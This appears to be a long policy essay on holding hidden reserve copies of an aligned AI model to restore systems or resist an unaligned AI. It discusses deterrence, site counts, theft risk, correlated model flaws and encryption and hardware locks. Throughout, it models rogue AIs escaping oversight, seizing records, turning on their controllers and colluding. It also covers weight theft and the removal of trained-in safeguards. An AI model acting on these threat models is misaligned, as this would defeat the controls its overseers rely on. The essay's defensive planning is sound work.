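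The AI also has to know about the reserve. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence between states, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI. They say each state's readiness to act must be common knowledge, or a rival may misread an attack and escalate.

Goldstein's bargaining model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* shows how secrecy could lead to war. War destroys resources, so both sides should prefer a deal, but they may fail to reach one if they disagree about who would win.

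Suppose humans and an AI are competing for resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. The AI doesn't know about the reserve and puts its own chance of winning at 80%, so it expects 80 minus 10, or 70, from a war. The humans know about the reserve and put the AI's chance at 40%, so they expect 50. Neither side will accept less than it expects from a war, so together they demand at least 120, which is more than the 100 available. If the AI learned of the reserve and agreed with the human estimate, it would expect only 30. The minimum demands would then total 80, and a deal would be possible. These figures are only illustrative. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI of roughly human power, because a vastly stronger AI would have little reason to bargain.

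The obvious compromise is to announce the reserve and hide its location, as states do with missile submarines. Weights are so easy to copy that an opponent would probably believe an announcement of hidden copies, but it might doubt that anyone could use them. To remove that doubt, the controllers would have to show that they had chips, electricity and people able to give the order, all of which a searcher could look for. A public test would be the most convincing proof, but it could expose a whole site.

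Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. The controllers of a reserve could likewise reveal that it exists and roughly what it is for, but not how many copies there are or where they are.

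This would be harder to sustain against an AI than against a foreign government. Before anyone realised it was unaligned, the AI might have handled purchase orders or drafted plans for the organisation that built the reserve, so it would be prudent to assume that it knows whatever those documents contain. A reserve meant only for restoration avoids much of this problem, since it works just as well if the opponent has never heard of it.

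### How much hardware a copy needs

For a sense of scale, Mistral Large 4 (October 2026), from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes.

Such models run on chips called accelerators. If each has 141 gigabytes of memory, the 1,050 gigabytes of weights need eight accelerators (1,050 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.4). That leaves 78 gigabytes for working memory, where the system keeps track of the text it is handling. Long documents or many simultaneous tasks would need more.

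Eight accelerators fit in one server, so the hardware for a minimal copy could sit in a locked room. Loading the copy would take almost an hour and a half from a hard drive that reads 200 megabytes a second, or three and a half minutes from a solid-state drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second. The controllers might easily take longer to agree on the order than the server would take to load the copy.

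A single server has limited computing power, however. It may have enough to advise engineers on repairing a power grid, but hardly enough to chase an AI across the world's networks. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres used to develop leading models are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily. A reserve built for fighting would therefore need either a conspicuous site of its own or access to someone else's data centre during a crisis.

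Even a single hidden server leaves records that could reveal its location. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where high-end chips are at all times, by tracking shipments and inventories and by adding location features to the chips. These measures would make it harder for terrorists to build up hardware, but they would also create records of the reserve's hiding places that an unaligned AI could steal.

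### How quickly a stored copy falls behind

The most convenient measure of ageing is the task horizon, published by the research organisation METR. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully in half of its attempts. If horizons double every four months, a copy frozen for a year has one eighth of the horizon of the newest models. For example, it can manage a two-hour task when the newest models can manage a 16-hour one.

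The doubling time is uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 89 days since 2024, which would leave a year-old copy with about one seventeenth of the leading horizon. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires models to succeed 80% of the time. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was about seven months, and at that pace the copy would have about three tenths of the leading horizon.

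It is also hard to tell whether the trend has continued. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached. It does not seem to have published a horizon for the strongest models released since the summer, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In March it had corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. And a year-old copy with a horizon one eighth as long may be more than one eighth as useful, because it could still be very good at short tasks, and many repair jobs consist of these.

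Ageing therefore most weakens a reserve meant for fighting, because the copy's opponent may be newer, though a rogue AI stuck on a few stolen computers may not be improving much either. The effect on deterrence depends on what the opponent expects. Goldstein argues that shifts in relative power make war more likely, because neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance has changed. An AI that expected the reserve to become obsolete could wait, while one that learned of a coming upgrade would have a reason to attack first. The controllers can replace old copies, but each replacement needs its own approval and checks.

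### Three levels of readiness

A dormant copy stored next to a switched-off server is a middle option between a dormant copy alone and a running one. The table compares all three. Its entries are deductions from how AI models run, since nobody has published tests of such a reserve.

| | Dormant copy | Dormant copy with hardware | Running copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start work | Hours if suitable chips are available, otherwise weeks or never | Minutes to hours | Seconds |
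| What a searcher could detect | A drive and perhaps its guards | Records of the chips, and the site | Electricity use, heat and network traffic |
| Theft | Easy to carry away, but the thief needs chips | The thief could take a complete working system | An intruder might copy it through the network |
| Mistaken activation | Needs someone to find and connect hardware | One fault or insider might be enough | Already on, so the danger is action without an order |
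| Value drift | None while stored | None while stored | Possible if it learns or keeps memories |
| Loss of outside power | The file survives but may have nothing to run on | Usable if the site has its own supply | Stops unless the site has its own supply |

A dormant copy stored with its hardware looks best for restoration. It can start within the hour, cannot drift and doesn't depend on a data centre surviving the attack. A file without hardware is a cheap extra, useful if some chips survive the crisis. Deterrence also needs the hardware, since an attacker has little to fear from a copy that can't run until someone finds eight accelerators after a catastrophe.

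Fighting is the only purpose that strongly justifies keeping copies running, and it also creates pressure for triggers that do not wait for people. A reserve meant for fighting therefore has the weakest "never" protection, the greatest need for current models, and the most visible hardware. The designers could keep a few copies running for speed and the rest dormant, but an unaligned AI might then corrupt the running copies first and use them to find the dormant ones.

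### The case against having a reserve

One objection is that people might mistake the reserve for a rogue AI. A powerful model that suddenly starts up on unregistered hardware and contacts other computers looks very much like one. In RAND's exercises, the players' responses depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack, and some of the responses were incompatible. Whoever they blamed, the players favoured isolating data centres that might be compromised, which could include the reserve's. Some also thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

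Dormant copies reduce this problem because they give off no signals before activation. The controllers could also tell a few foreign officials in advance how to recognise the reserve, but an unaligned AI that learned the recognition signal could imitate it.

A second objection is that a reserve could undermine agreements between states. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a scheme that relies on each state's AI projects staying visible and open to sabotage. They warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could frighten a rival, and Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as confirmation of hostile intent if a state hardened its projects and refused inspection. A hidden copy would also defeat one of the gentler forms of sabotage, corrupting a model's weights, because the owners could restore them from the reserve. A rival might then turn to missiles instead.

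Other analysts see resilience as stabilising. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War to argue that the United States should deter conflict over AI by making its AI systems and the industry around them more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. The disagreement resembles an old one about nuclear weapons. Missile defences worried rivals because they might let their owner strike first and escape retaliation. Hidden submarines were more reassuring because they mainly made a surprise attack pointless.

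A reserve with the latest model and a secret data centre might be able to support the project that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, in which huge numbers of AI systems design their own successors. A few older models with one server each could not. States could therefore declare the size of their reserves and let inspectors check the total amount of hardware without learning where every site is. That would reassure a rival government, but it would also give an unaligned AI another set of records to steal.

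The last objection is that the money and people would do more good elsewhere. Gruetzemacher's own priorities are secure food and medicine supplies, backup power, robots that stop without regular human authorisation, and physical shutdown switches for power plants. These would help whether or not anyone had an aligned AI to hide, and some would also help in ordinary disasters. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive one. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that defences that could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also protect against people who misused an obedient one. A reserve doesn't protect against misuse, and a stolen copy could increase the danger. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness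 and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) urges governments to protect model weights better, and every extra copy adds to what must be protected.

The reply is that a small reserve is cheap compared with a national food programme, and that it could help people work out which software is safe to switch back on after a shutdown. Stocks of grain keep people alive during the shutdown but can't help with that. This is a reasonable defence of a few dormant copies kept for restoration. It is much less convincing for a fighting reserve, which would need large amounts of hardware, frequent new models and many of the security experts whom power companies and hospitals are also trying to hire.

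## Choosing how many copies to keep and where

A reserve kept for restoration might hold two dormant copies or twenty. Choosing a number means comparing how much each extra copy adds to the chance of survival and to the risk of theft.

### If the sites are independent

Suppose each of n sites holds a full copy. Each site has a chance s of surviving an attack and a chance q of losing its copy to a thief, and events at one site do not affect the others. The attacker destroys every copy with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so at least one survives with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, thieves take at least one copy with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. *Robust secret storage in networks* (2026) gives equivalent formulas for a network in which every computer stores the whole secret.

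The designers then need a way to compare the two harms. Let the harm of needing the reserve and finding no surviving copy be 1, and let c be the harm of a theft on the same scale. If there is a 10% chance that people will need the reserve, the expected loss is:

0.1(1 − s)ⁿ + c[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

The table assumes that s is 0.5 and q is 0.02. All of these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

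| Sites | Chance that at least one copy survives | Chance of at least one theft | Expected loss if c = 1 | Expected loss if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0% | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 75% | 4.0% | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 5.9% | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 9.6% | 0.099 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18.3% | 0.183 | 0.018 |

If a theft would do as much harm as having no surviving copy, the best number of sites is two. If it would do a tenth as much, the best number is five, and at a hundredth it is nine. If a theft would do more than two and a half times as much harm as having no surviving copy, the best number is zero.

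The best number of copies depends heavily on c because each new site halves the remaining chance of being left with nothing, but adds nearly as much risk of theft as the first did. The tenth site therefore adds very little protection for almost the same risk. The designers can't do much about the attacker's strength, but they can lower c with a good lock. If a thief could use only one stolen copy in ten, c would fall from 1 to 0.1, and the best number would rise from two to five. American generals accepted a similar tradeoff when they agreed to coded locks for weapons near the front. But a lock that keeps out the rightful controllers is as bad for them as losing the copy.

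The formula counts only whether any theft happens, because a second identical set of weights gives a thief nothing new. The designers could instead split the file into pieces so that anyone would need all of them to use it. That makes theft very unlikely, but five pieces stored at five such sites would have only a 3% chance of all surviving. Threshold schemes, which need only some of the pieces, fall between these extremes.

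Librarians have long faced the "always" half of this problem. DSHR's Blog (2010) puts the minimum for LOCKSS, a system for preserving digital material, at about seven copies. The number comes from experience, and the post criticizes people for repeating it as if it applied to every system. It also calls the search for a figure derived from data "futile". Unlike an AI reserve, a library loses little if somebody copies its journals, so seven copies are probably too many for a reserve with weak locks.

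### When one event reaches every site

*Balancing theft and corruption threats by data partition in cloud system* (Xing and Levitin, 2017) assumes, as the table does, that break-ins at different servers are independent. Real sites have things in common, so this assumption makes dispersal look better than it is.

Suppose that a single event, with probability b, exposes every site and the attacker destroys all the copies. The chance that at least one survives becomes (1 − b)[1 − (1 − s)ⁿ], which can't exceed 1 − b however many sites there are. If b is 5%, five sites give a 92.0% chance of survival and ten give 94.9%. Halving b would raise the figure for five sites to 94.5%, nearly as high as doubling the number of sites would, without adding to the risk of theft.

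Engineers call such events common-cause failures. Jones (2025), writing for NASA in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, says that they typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that adding identical units beyond two or three usually improves reliability very little. A tenth of each site's 50% chance of loss gives the 5% in the example. But that proportion comes from equipment that fails through accidents or mistakes. An intelligent attacker would look for common causes, so a reserve's planners should expect them to account for a larger share of losses.

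A single cause, such as a shared supplier, can compromise every copy. If every site has the same make of drive, a hidden defect or a malicious change to its built-in software could ruin all the copies. A list of sites would also expose them all, and invoices, guard rosters and a courier's diary could each reveal the same addresses. One technician who services every site could sabotage them all. And since the weights are identical, an attacker who finds an input that makes one copy misbehave can use it on every other copy.

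*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures with a common external cause from cascading failures, in which one failure causes another. Adding sites affects these two dangers differently. If every site uses the same defective make of drive, thirty sites are in as much danger from it as three. But if papers at each site reveal where the others are, the capture of one can lead to the capture of the rest, and each new site is another place where this could begin.

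For example, suppose each site has a 50% chance of falling to the attacker, and each site that falls has a 10% chance of exposing all the others, which are then lost too. The chance that at least one copy survives is 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ, where n is the number of sites. The first term is the chance that no captured site exposes the others, and the second subtracts the chance that every site falls without any of them doing so. Survival peaks at 77% with four sites and drops to 60% with ten. Beyond four, extra sites harm the "always" side as well as the "never" side.

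### More guards and less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan described this kind of backfire in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan warned that the extra guards could make them less secure.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's main examples. A spare engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan supposes that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. He reports that Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more. An extra guard may likewise be working for the attackers.

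Unlike engines, people change their behavior when they have backups. Guards may do less because they expect their colleagues to make up for it, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers may take bigger risks because they believe a backup will save them. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, four senior managers at the company that made its booster rockets at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first, but the cold had weakened both seals.

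Having backups could make the custodians of a reserve less careful. A guard at one of ten sites may think a careless night matters little because nine other sites have copies. A government with a reserve might deploy risky AI systems sooner because it assumes it could recover from a disaster.

Guards can themselves be a danger. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. After death threats against Indira Gandhi in 1984, India posted extra security staff at her residence. That October, two of her guards assassinated her, one a longtime bodyguard and the other a recent addition. Conspiracies are also common enough to plan for, making up about 10% of the crimes in one database. Even a rule that two people must act together can fail. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped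 the families of two bank managers who together could open the vault.

It is less clear how often adding guards does more harm than good. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's numerical model of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed the rule so that each new guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then did much better than it ever did in Sagan's version and never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, it became almost perfectly effective. No public data showed which version was right, but Bunn thought his was more plausible because many facilities have large guard forces and those who run them evidently find them useful. He suggested using mock attacks to measure the effect.

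Yellman also thought an earlier article had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated an organisation that kept hiring guards whenever security seemed too low. When it hired faster than it could supervise people, infiltrators got in and security fell again before reaching its target. Shirking made the decline worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause one. The simulation starts from Sagan's assumptions, so it can't show how strong these effects are in real guard forces.

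Bunn's defence of larger guard forces also applies better to armed attacks than to the secret copying of a file. He points out that one traitor among twenty guards makes little difference when the others outnumber the attackers. But one person alone with a drive can copy it without fighting anyone. A reserve could therefore have many guards but give very few people access to the weights, and never let anyone near them alone. Bunn also warns that hurried recruitment means weaker background checks and less training, which is a reason to add sites slowly.

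### Identical copies or different models

The designers could reduce the danger of a shared flaw by storing different models. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a latent flaw that would make it turn on its controllers. With three copies of one model, there is a 10% chance that all three are flawed. With three models whose flaws are independent, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 10% to 27%. So diversity, like dispersal, makes it more likely both that some copy will work and that some copy will be dangerous.

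The extra danger matters less if the controllers start one model at a time, or let the models act only when a majority of them agree. If the models' flaws were independent, two or more of the three would be flawed only 2.8% of the time, but recent research on model errors gives good reason to doubt that they are independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong picked the same answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies had made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A reserve that bought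 from two suppliers might end up with almost the same model twice. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares 130 models with models from other developers and also finds that mistakes become more alike as models improve.

Some pairs of models are more independent than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) roughly measured how alike 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions, since sets of answers that share many patterns compress well together. They then measured shared mistakes on ten other benchmarks, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the most possible. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so careful selection could about halve the excess agreement but not remove it. Comparing only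 the meaning of the answers did not help, because the pairs it rated most and least similar shared almost the same number of mistakes.

Software tests have measured how much this overlap weakens voting. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among three programs gave 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all three. If the 43% carried over to flawed values, which nobody has shown, voting among three models would reduce the 10% risk to about 7% instead of 2.8%.

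*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) is more encouraging. Ron and colleagues used AI agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which people had separately written a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of the agents' programs, 48 passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Yet majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had none. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The same could happen with values if several developers train their models on similar descriptions of good behaviour and the models all misread the same passage.

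Voting can give worse results than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes. The controllers of a reserve would probably do better to rely on their best model and use others as spares and critics. All these studies measure wrong answers and faulty code, so they are only indirect evidence about whether different models would betray people together or be vulnerable to the same attack.

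The closest published model of redundant alignment, from quevivasbien's blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment*, is about running systems that police one another. Each of n AIs has a random level of capability and a small chance of going out of control, averaging 5%. The others can shut down an out-of-control AI if their combined capability, reduced by the difficulty of working together, is greater than its own. Adding more AIs helps only if they can cooperate to some degree, because without cooperation only the most capable AI can escape, however many there are. For AIs of fairly similar capability, quevivasbien estimates with 95% confidence that the chance of one escaping is at most 15% with ten AIs and at most 1% with 200. Once the AIs have improved for some time and their capabilities have spread apart, the chance is still quite likely to be above 10%, even with 200.

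Dormant copies can't police other AIs, so the result applies only to a reserve that keeps several copies running. Identical copies would have equal capability, which helps in this model. But they would also share any flaw that made one go out of control, so there might be no sound copy left to stop it. The post mentions that errant AIs could cooperate, but leaves this out of the calculation.

On this evidence, two or three models from different developers are worth the extra trouble, provided someone first tests how often they make the same mistakes. Adding models from more developers without such tests would increase the chance of storing a bad model and might not make the reserve more reliable.

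### One state or several

A reserve in one country is under one government and one set of laws. However, a coup, a corrupt leader, a badly planned national shutdown or the collapse of the country's electricity grid could affect every site at once.

Putting some copies abroad reduces these risks, but each host government can send soldiers or secret police to seize its copy, or secretly duplicate it. Suppose three sites at home each have the 2% chance of theft from the table and two abroad each have a 10% chance. The chance of at least one theft would be 24%, compared with 9.6% for five sites at home, so foreign sites need much stronger locks.

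Each ally could store its own aligned model on its own territory. No ally would then have to trust another with its weights, and the models might share fewer flaws. But each government could also use its reserve without asking the others. No published work seems to compare these arrangements for AI, so the arguments for each are inferences.

### Secret or declared

A reserve whose existence is public can still have secret sites. These are harder to attack but also harder to supervise, since few inspectors can know about them and the staff can hide their mistakes. Arms Control Wonk (2009) raises a similar worry about Pakistan when discussing a report by the journalist Seymour Hersh, applying Sagan's argument to a possible second arsenal outside the country's usual nuclear depots.

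The designers could combine the two by declaring one heavily guarded site and hiding two or three more. Outsiders could inspect the procedures and watch tests at the declared site. Its staff should know nothing about the hidden sites, and its records should not mention them, because otherwise its capture could start the cascade described earlier.

Somebody still has to know where the hidden copies are. If one official keeps all the addresses, they could be lost if that person dies or revealed if that person is arrested. It would be safer to give each address to two or three people in different institutions, with nobody knowing them all. But this makes the whole reserve harder to audit, and the auditors could lead an attacker from site to site.

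### Connected or isolated

A network would let the controllers check every copy and update them all in minutes. It could give an intruder the same reach.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, draft rules for protecting AI companies against the most capable states. They plan for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The network used to develop and run protected models would have no connection to outside networks. Within it, each area whose computers can read the weights directly would have to be in a single building. Links between separate facilities could run through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Large data transfers out of the weight areas would have to use encrypted physical media. The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure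 a long-distance link against such attackers, even with several encryption devices in a row.

These rules are for laboratories that use their models every day. A dormant reserve needs no such links, so there is less reason to accept the risk. The draft also requires every facility on the network to meet the full standard, including guarded double doors and shielding against radio leaks. If a government applied this rule to a reserve, the tenth site would cost about as much as the second. If it instead spread a fixed budget over more sites, each would be easier to rob, and the risk of theft would grow faster than the table suggests.

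Isolation makes some thefts harder to notice. The custodians of an unplugged drive might keep it in a sealed container and check the seal, but Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 kinds of seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspection detecting it. Cameras and surprise visits by people from outside the site would also help, though someone searching for the drive could follow the visitors to it.

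Updates to isolated sites must travel by courier, and a corrupted update could ruin every site as surely as a network attack. The controllers could deliver each new version to only some of the sites and keep the previous version at the others until they had tested the new one. The older copies would be less capable, but tampering with the new version would not affect them.

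## Making a stolen copy unusable

The case for keeping copies at more than a few sites depends on a lock that stops thieves from using stolen weights. In a nuclear weapon, a permissive action link (PAL) blocks a step that every detonation requires. Unencrypted weights have no such step, since any suitable computer can run them. Encryption adds one, because the weights must then be decrypted with a key before use. Designers can also build locks into the chips, give a third party a veto, or try to train a lock into the model.

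If a stolen model's weights are not locked, the thief needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other requirements. One is computing power, which it estimates would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, which the thief might work out from the weights.

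### Encrypting the stored file

Encryption turns the weights into what looks like random data, and only someone with the key, a long secret number, can turn them back. A thief who steals the drive still lacks the key, so they can't use the weights.

A PAL can have a short code because it allows only a few wrong guesses. A thief can guess at an encrypted file without limit, and can copy it to a thousand computers to guess faster. At a billion guesses a second, a twelve-digit code would last at most 17 minutes. But the owners can use a longer key. A common size is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A thief who tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Unlimited guessing is mainly a problem if the owners rely on a password short enough to remember.

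A sensible thief would look for the key rather than try to break the encryption. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026), which is about models on consumer devices, notes that even encrypted weights require someone to store a secret key. For a reserve, the obvious precaution is to keep the key far from the drive, but a disaster can then separate the two. If the key is lost, the owners can recover nothing from the encrypted copy, whereas a government that forgot a PAL's code could still take the weapon apart and reuse its fissile material.

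Encrypting the stored file also stops helping once the copy is switched on. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an attacker with access to the machine may be able to read them then (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026).

### Decrypting only inside a protected processor

Chip makers have tried to close this gap with trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that even the computer's administrator cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of AI chips. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party checks the signed measurement, a step called attestation. The AI chip releases its session keys only if the check succeeds. The hardware then protects the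 weights in memory and as they move between chips. A thief who has copied the encrypted file, or even taken over the machine's operating system, still lacks an approved processor running approved software.

Physical access makes an attack much easier. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, both published in 2025, that extracted secrets from protected processors with a device fitted to the machine's memory. Fixing the underlying weakness requires new hardware, but a guarded data centre is much safer because an attacker has to reach the machine to fit the device. Nvidia's own security model doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

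Model weights are easier to protect than research know-how, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), because weights "can be centralized and secured", while know-how spreads through documents and conversations. A dispersed reserve gives up part of that advantage. A server in a basement with two guards may be protected more like a consumer device than a data centre, and *Tessera* (2026) recovered all the weights of three small models from a commercial AI device without exploiting any software flaw. *Tessera* proposes a chip that decrypts weights only as they enter its internal memory, and projects that the chip would still read them at 98% of the maximum speed. Slow performance is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to better protection.

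Hardware locks also become less secure with age. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract an older AMD server processor's root secret, which its other protections depend on. A server that has been switched off for five years could have flaws that became public while it was in storage.

A protected processor can fail the always requirement. Nvidia's design does not prevent whoever controls the host computer from shutting the service down. Remote attestation fails if the network is down, so an isolated site would need its own attestation equipment, which a thief might also take. If the lock ties the weights to one chip, the copy is lost when that chip fails.

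*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways to tie a model's weights to a chip. Designers can use tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, so that the weights run correctly only on the matching chip, or they can burn the weights permanently into the silicon. Guards could count chips with burned-in weights as they count warheads, and a thief would have to take one or laboriously copy its circuits, but nobody could update the weights. A fingerprint is less drastic, since the owners could prepare a separate encrypted file for each of several spare chips.

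Gekker and colleagues doubt that protected processors can hold off the most capable states, because even the best arrangements depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. They propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights, run the model inside and release only its answers. Of all these locks, the module most resembles a PAL. It is probably several years from production, and leading firms estimate that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years. A rival could still train another model to imitate the module's answers, but only once someone activates the copy, since a dormant copy gives no answers.

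### Requiring a third party's approval

Under a scheme called model locking, chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could run the model outside approved machines until an oversight body released the key. That body could be a regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, credit the idea to a 2024 report by James Petrie and others. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect model locking to need modified chips and one to five years of research, and they note that it wouldn't stop the developer from misusing its own model.

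*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could make stolen weights unusable. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Weights could leave the case only in encrypted form, and perhaps only particular other devices could decrypt them, so a thief who copied the file would also need one of those devices. A thief who stole a device and tried to open it would probably destroy it, because the device would erase its secrets and could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip.

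Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise an unaligned AI might be able to disable every site with one message. But they suggest that the second processor could block the chip unless it received regular software updates, for example every three months. A site cut off by a disaster would then lock itself within three months, and a server that had spent a year in storage would not start. A reserve could use a much longer interval, but old flaws would then go unpatched. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that time-dependent rules need a reliable clock, which in a reserve would have to keep running through years of storage.

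Offline licensing is better suited to a disaster. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that perform a fixed amount of computation and then need a new licence, which a courier can deliver if there is no network. They propose it as a limit on training, but a reserve could use it to let each copy work for, say, 30 days before someone had to approve more. This would resemble pre-delegation with a time limit. A version in the chip's built-in software could be ready within a year, but a well-equipped attacker might tamper with it or forge licences.

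The rightful controllers must also be able to open each lock. Suppose five sites each have a 50% chance of surviving an attack. The protected hardware at a surviving site works 90% of the time, and the controllers can find the one shared key 95% of the time. They then have a 90% chance of starting at least one copy. If they also need a licensor whom they can reach only half the time, the chance falls to 45%. More sites would hardly help, because a missing licensor disables all of them.

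Suppose a thief has one chance in ten of defeating each lock, so the licence cuts the chance of using a stolen copy from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. In the earlier five-site example, the chance of theft was 9.6% and the chance of needing the reserve was 10%. If a usable stolen copy would do as much harm as having no reserve when it was needed, the licence would add about 0.045 to the expected loss and remove less than 0.001. The licence would be worth having only if the controllers could reach the licensor about 99% of the time.

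The same licence would be worth adding if it were the only lock, because it would then remove about 0.086 from the expected loss and add 0.048. These inputs are invented, and real locks can share a flaw, but it is still likely that the first lock prevents most of the harm from theft and that later ones mainly make the reserve less dependable.

### Training a lock into the model

A developer could train a model to give useless answers unless its instructions contained a secret phrase. This lock needs no special hardware, but a thief would need only the phrase to use the stolen copy.

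Retraining would probably remove a lock stored in the model's weights. Many safeguards in current models are also stored in the weights, and Gekker and colleagues report that researchers have removed them with relatively few training examples without reducing the models' capabilities. The lock should be about as easy to remove. Owners who lost the phrase could also retrain the model, if they had the hardware and the time. But if the model misread a genuine phrase during a disaster, they would have little chance to repair it.

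*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* also mentions watermarks, hidden marks that let an owner prove where a model came from. They do not prevent copying, but they could help investigators recognise a stolen reserve model if someone used it.

Encryption with a long key stored elsewhere is probably the best choice today for a dormant restoration reserve. Protected processors are a useful second layer as long as any of several machines can decrypt the file. A lock inside the model adds little protection. A compulsory licence is dangerous unless it lets the copy start work before anyone renews it.

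### When nobody knows about the theft

A PAL delays a thief, but the delay helps only if someone notices that the weapon is missing, and a theft of weights can easily go unnoticed. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an extreme case, in which malicious hardware inside a wireless device leaked the weights of four AI models to a nearby receiver without disturbing the device's normal operation. The method needs tampered hardware and a radio, so it doesn't threaten an unplugged drive. But the result suggests that owners should inspect the machines that will run a copy as carefully as they guard the file.

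Owners cannot take back a leaked model, because once the file has spread to many computers, they have no way of knowing whether they have deleted the last copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and Mistral.

A lock that only delays a thief still has some value, because a stolen model, like a stored one, becomes less useful against newer systems as it ages. Ageing doesn't reduce what the model can do, though, so one that could help someone engineer a virus could still do so five years later.

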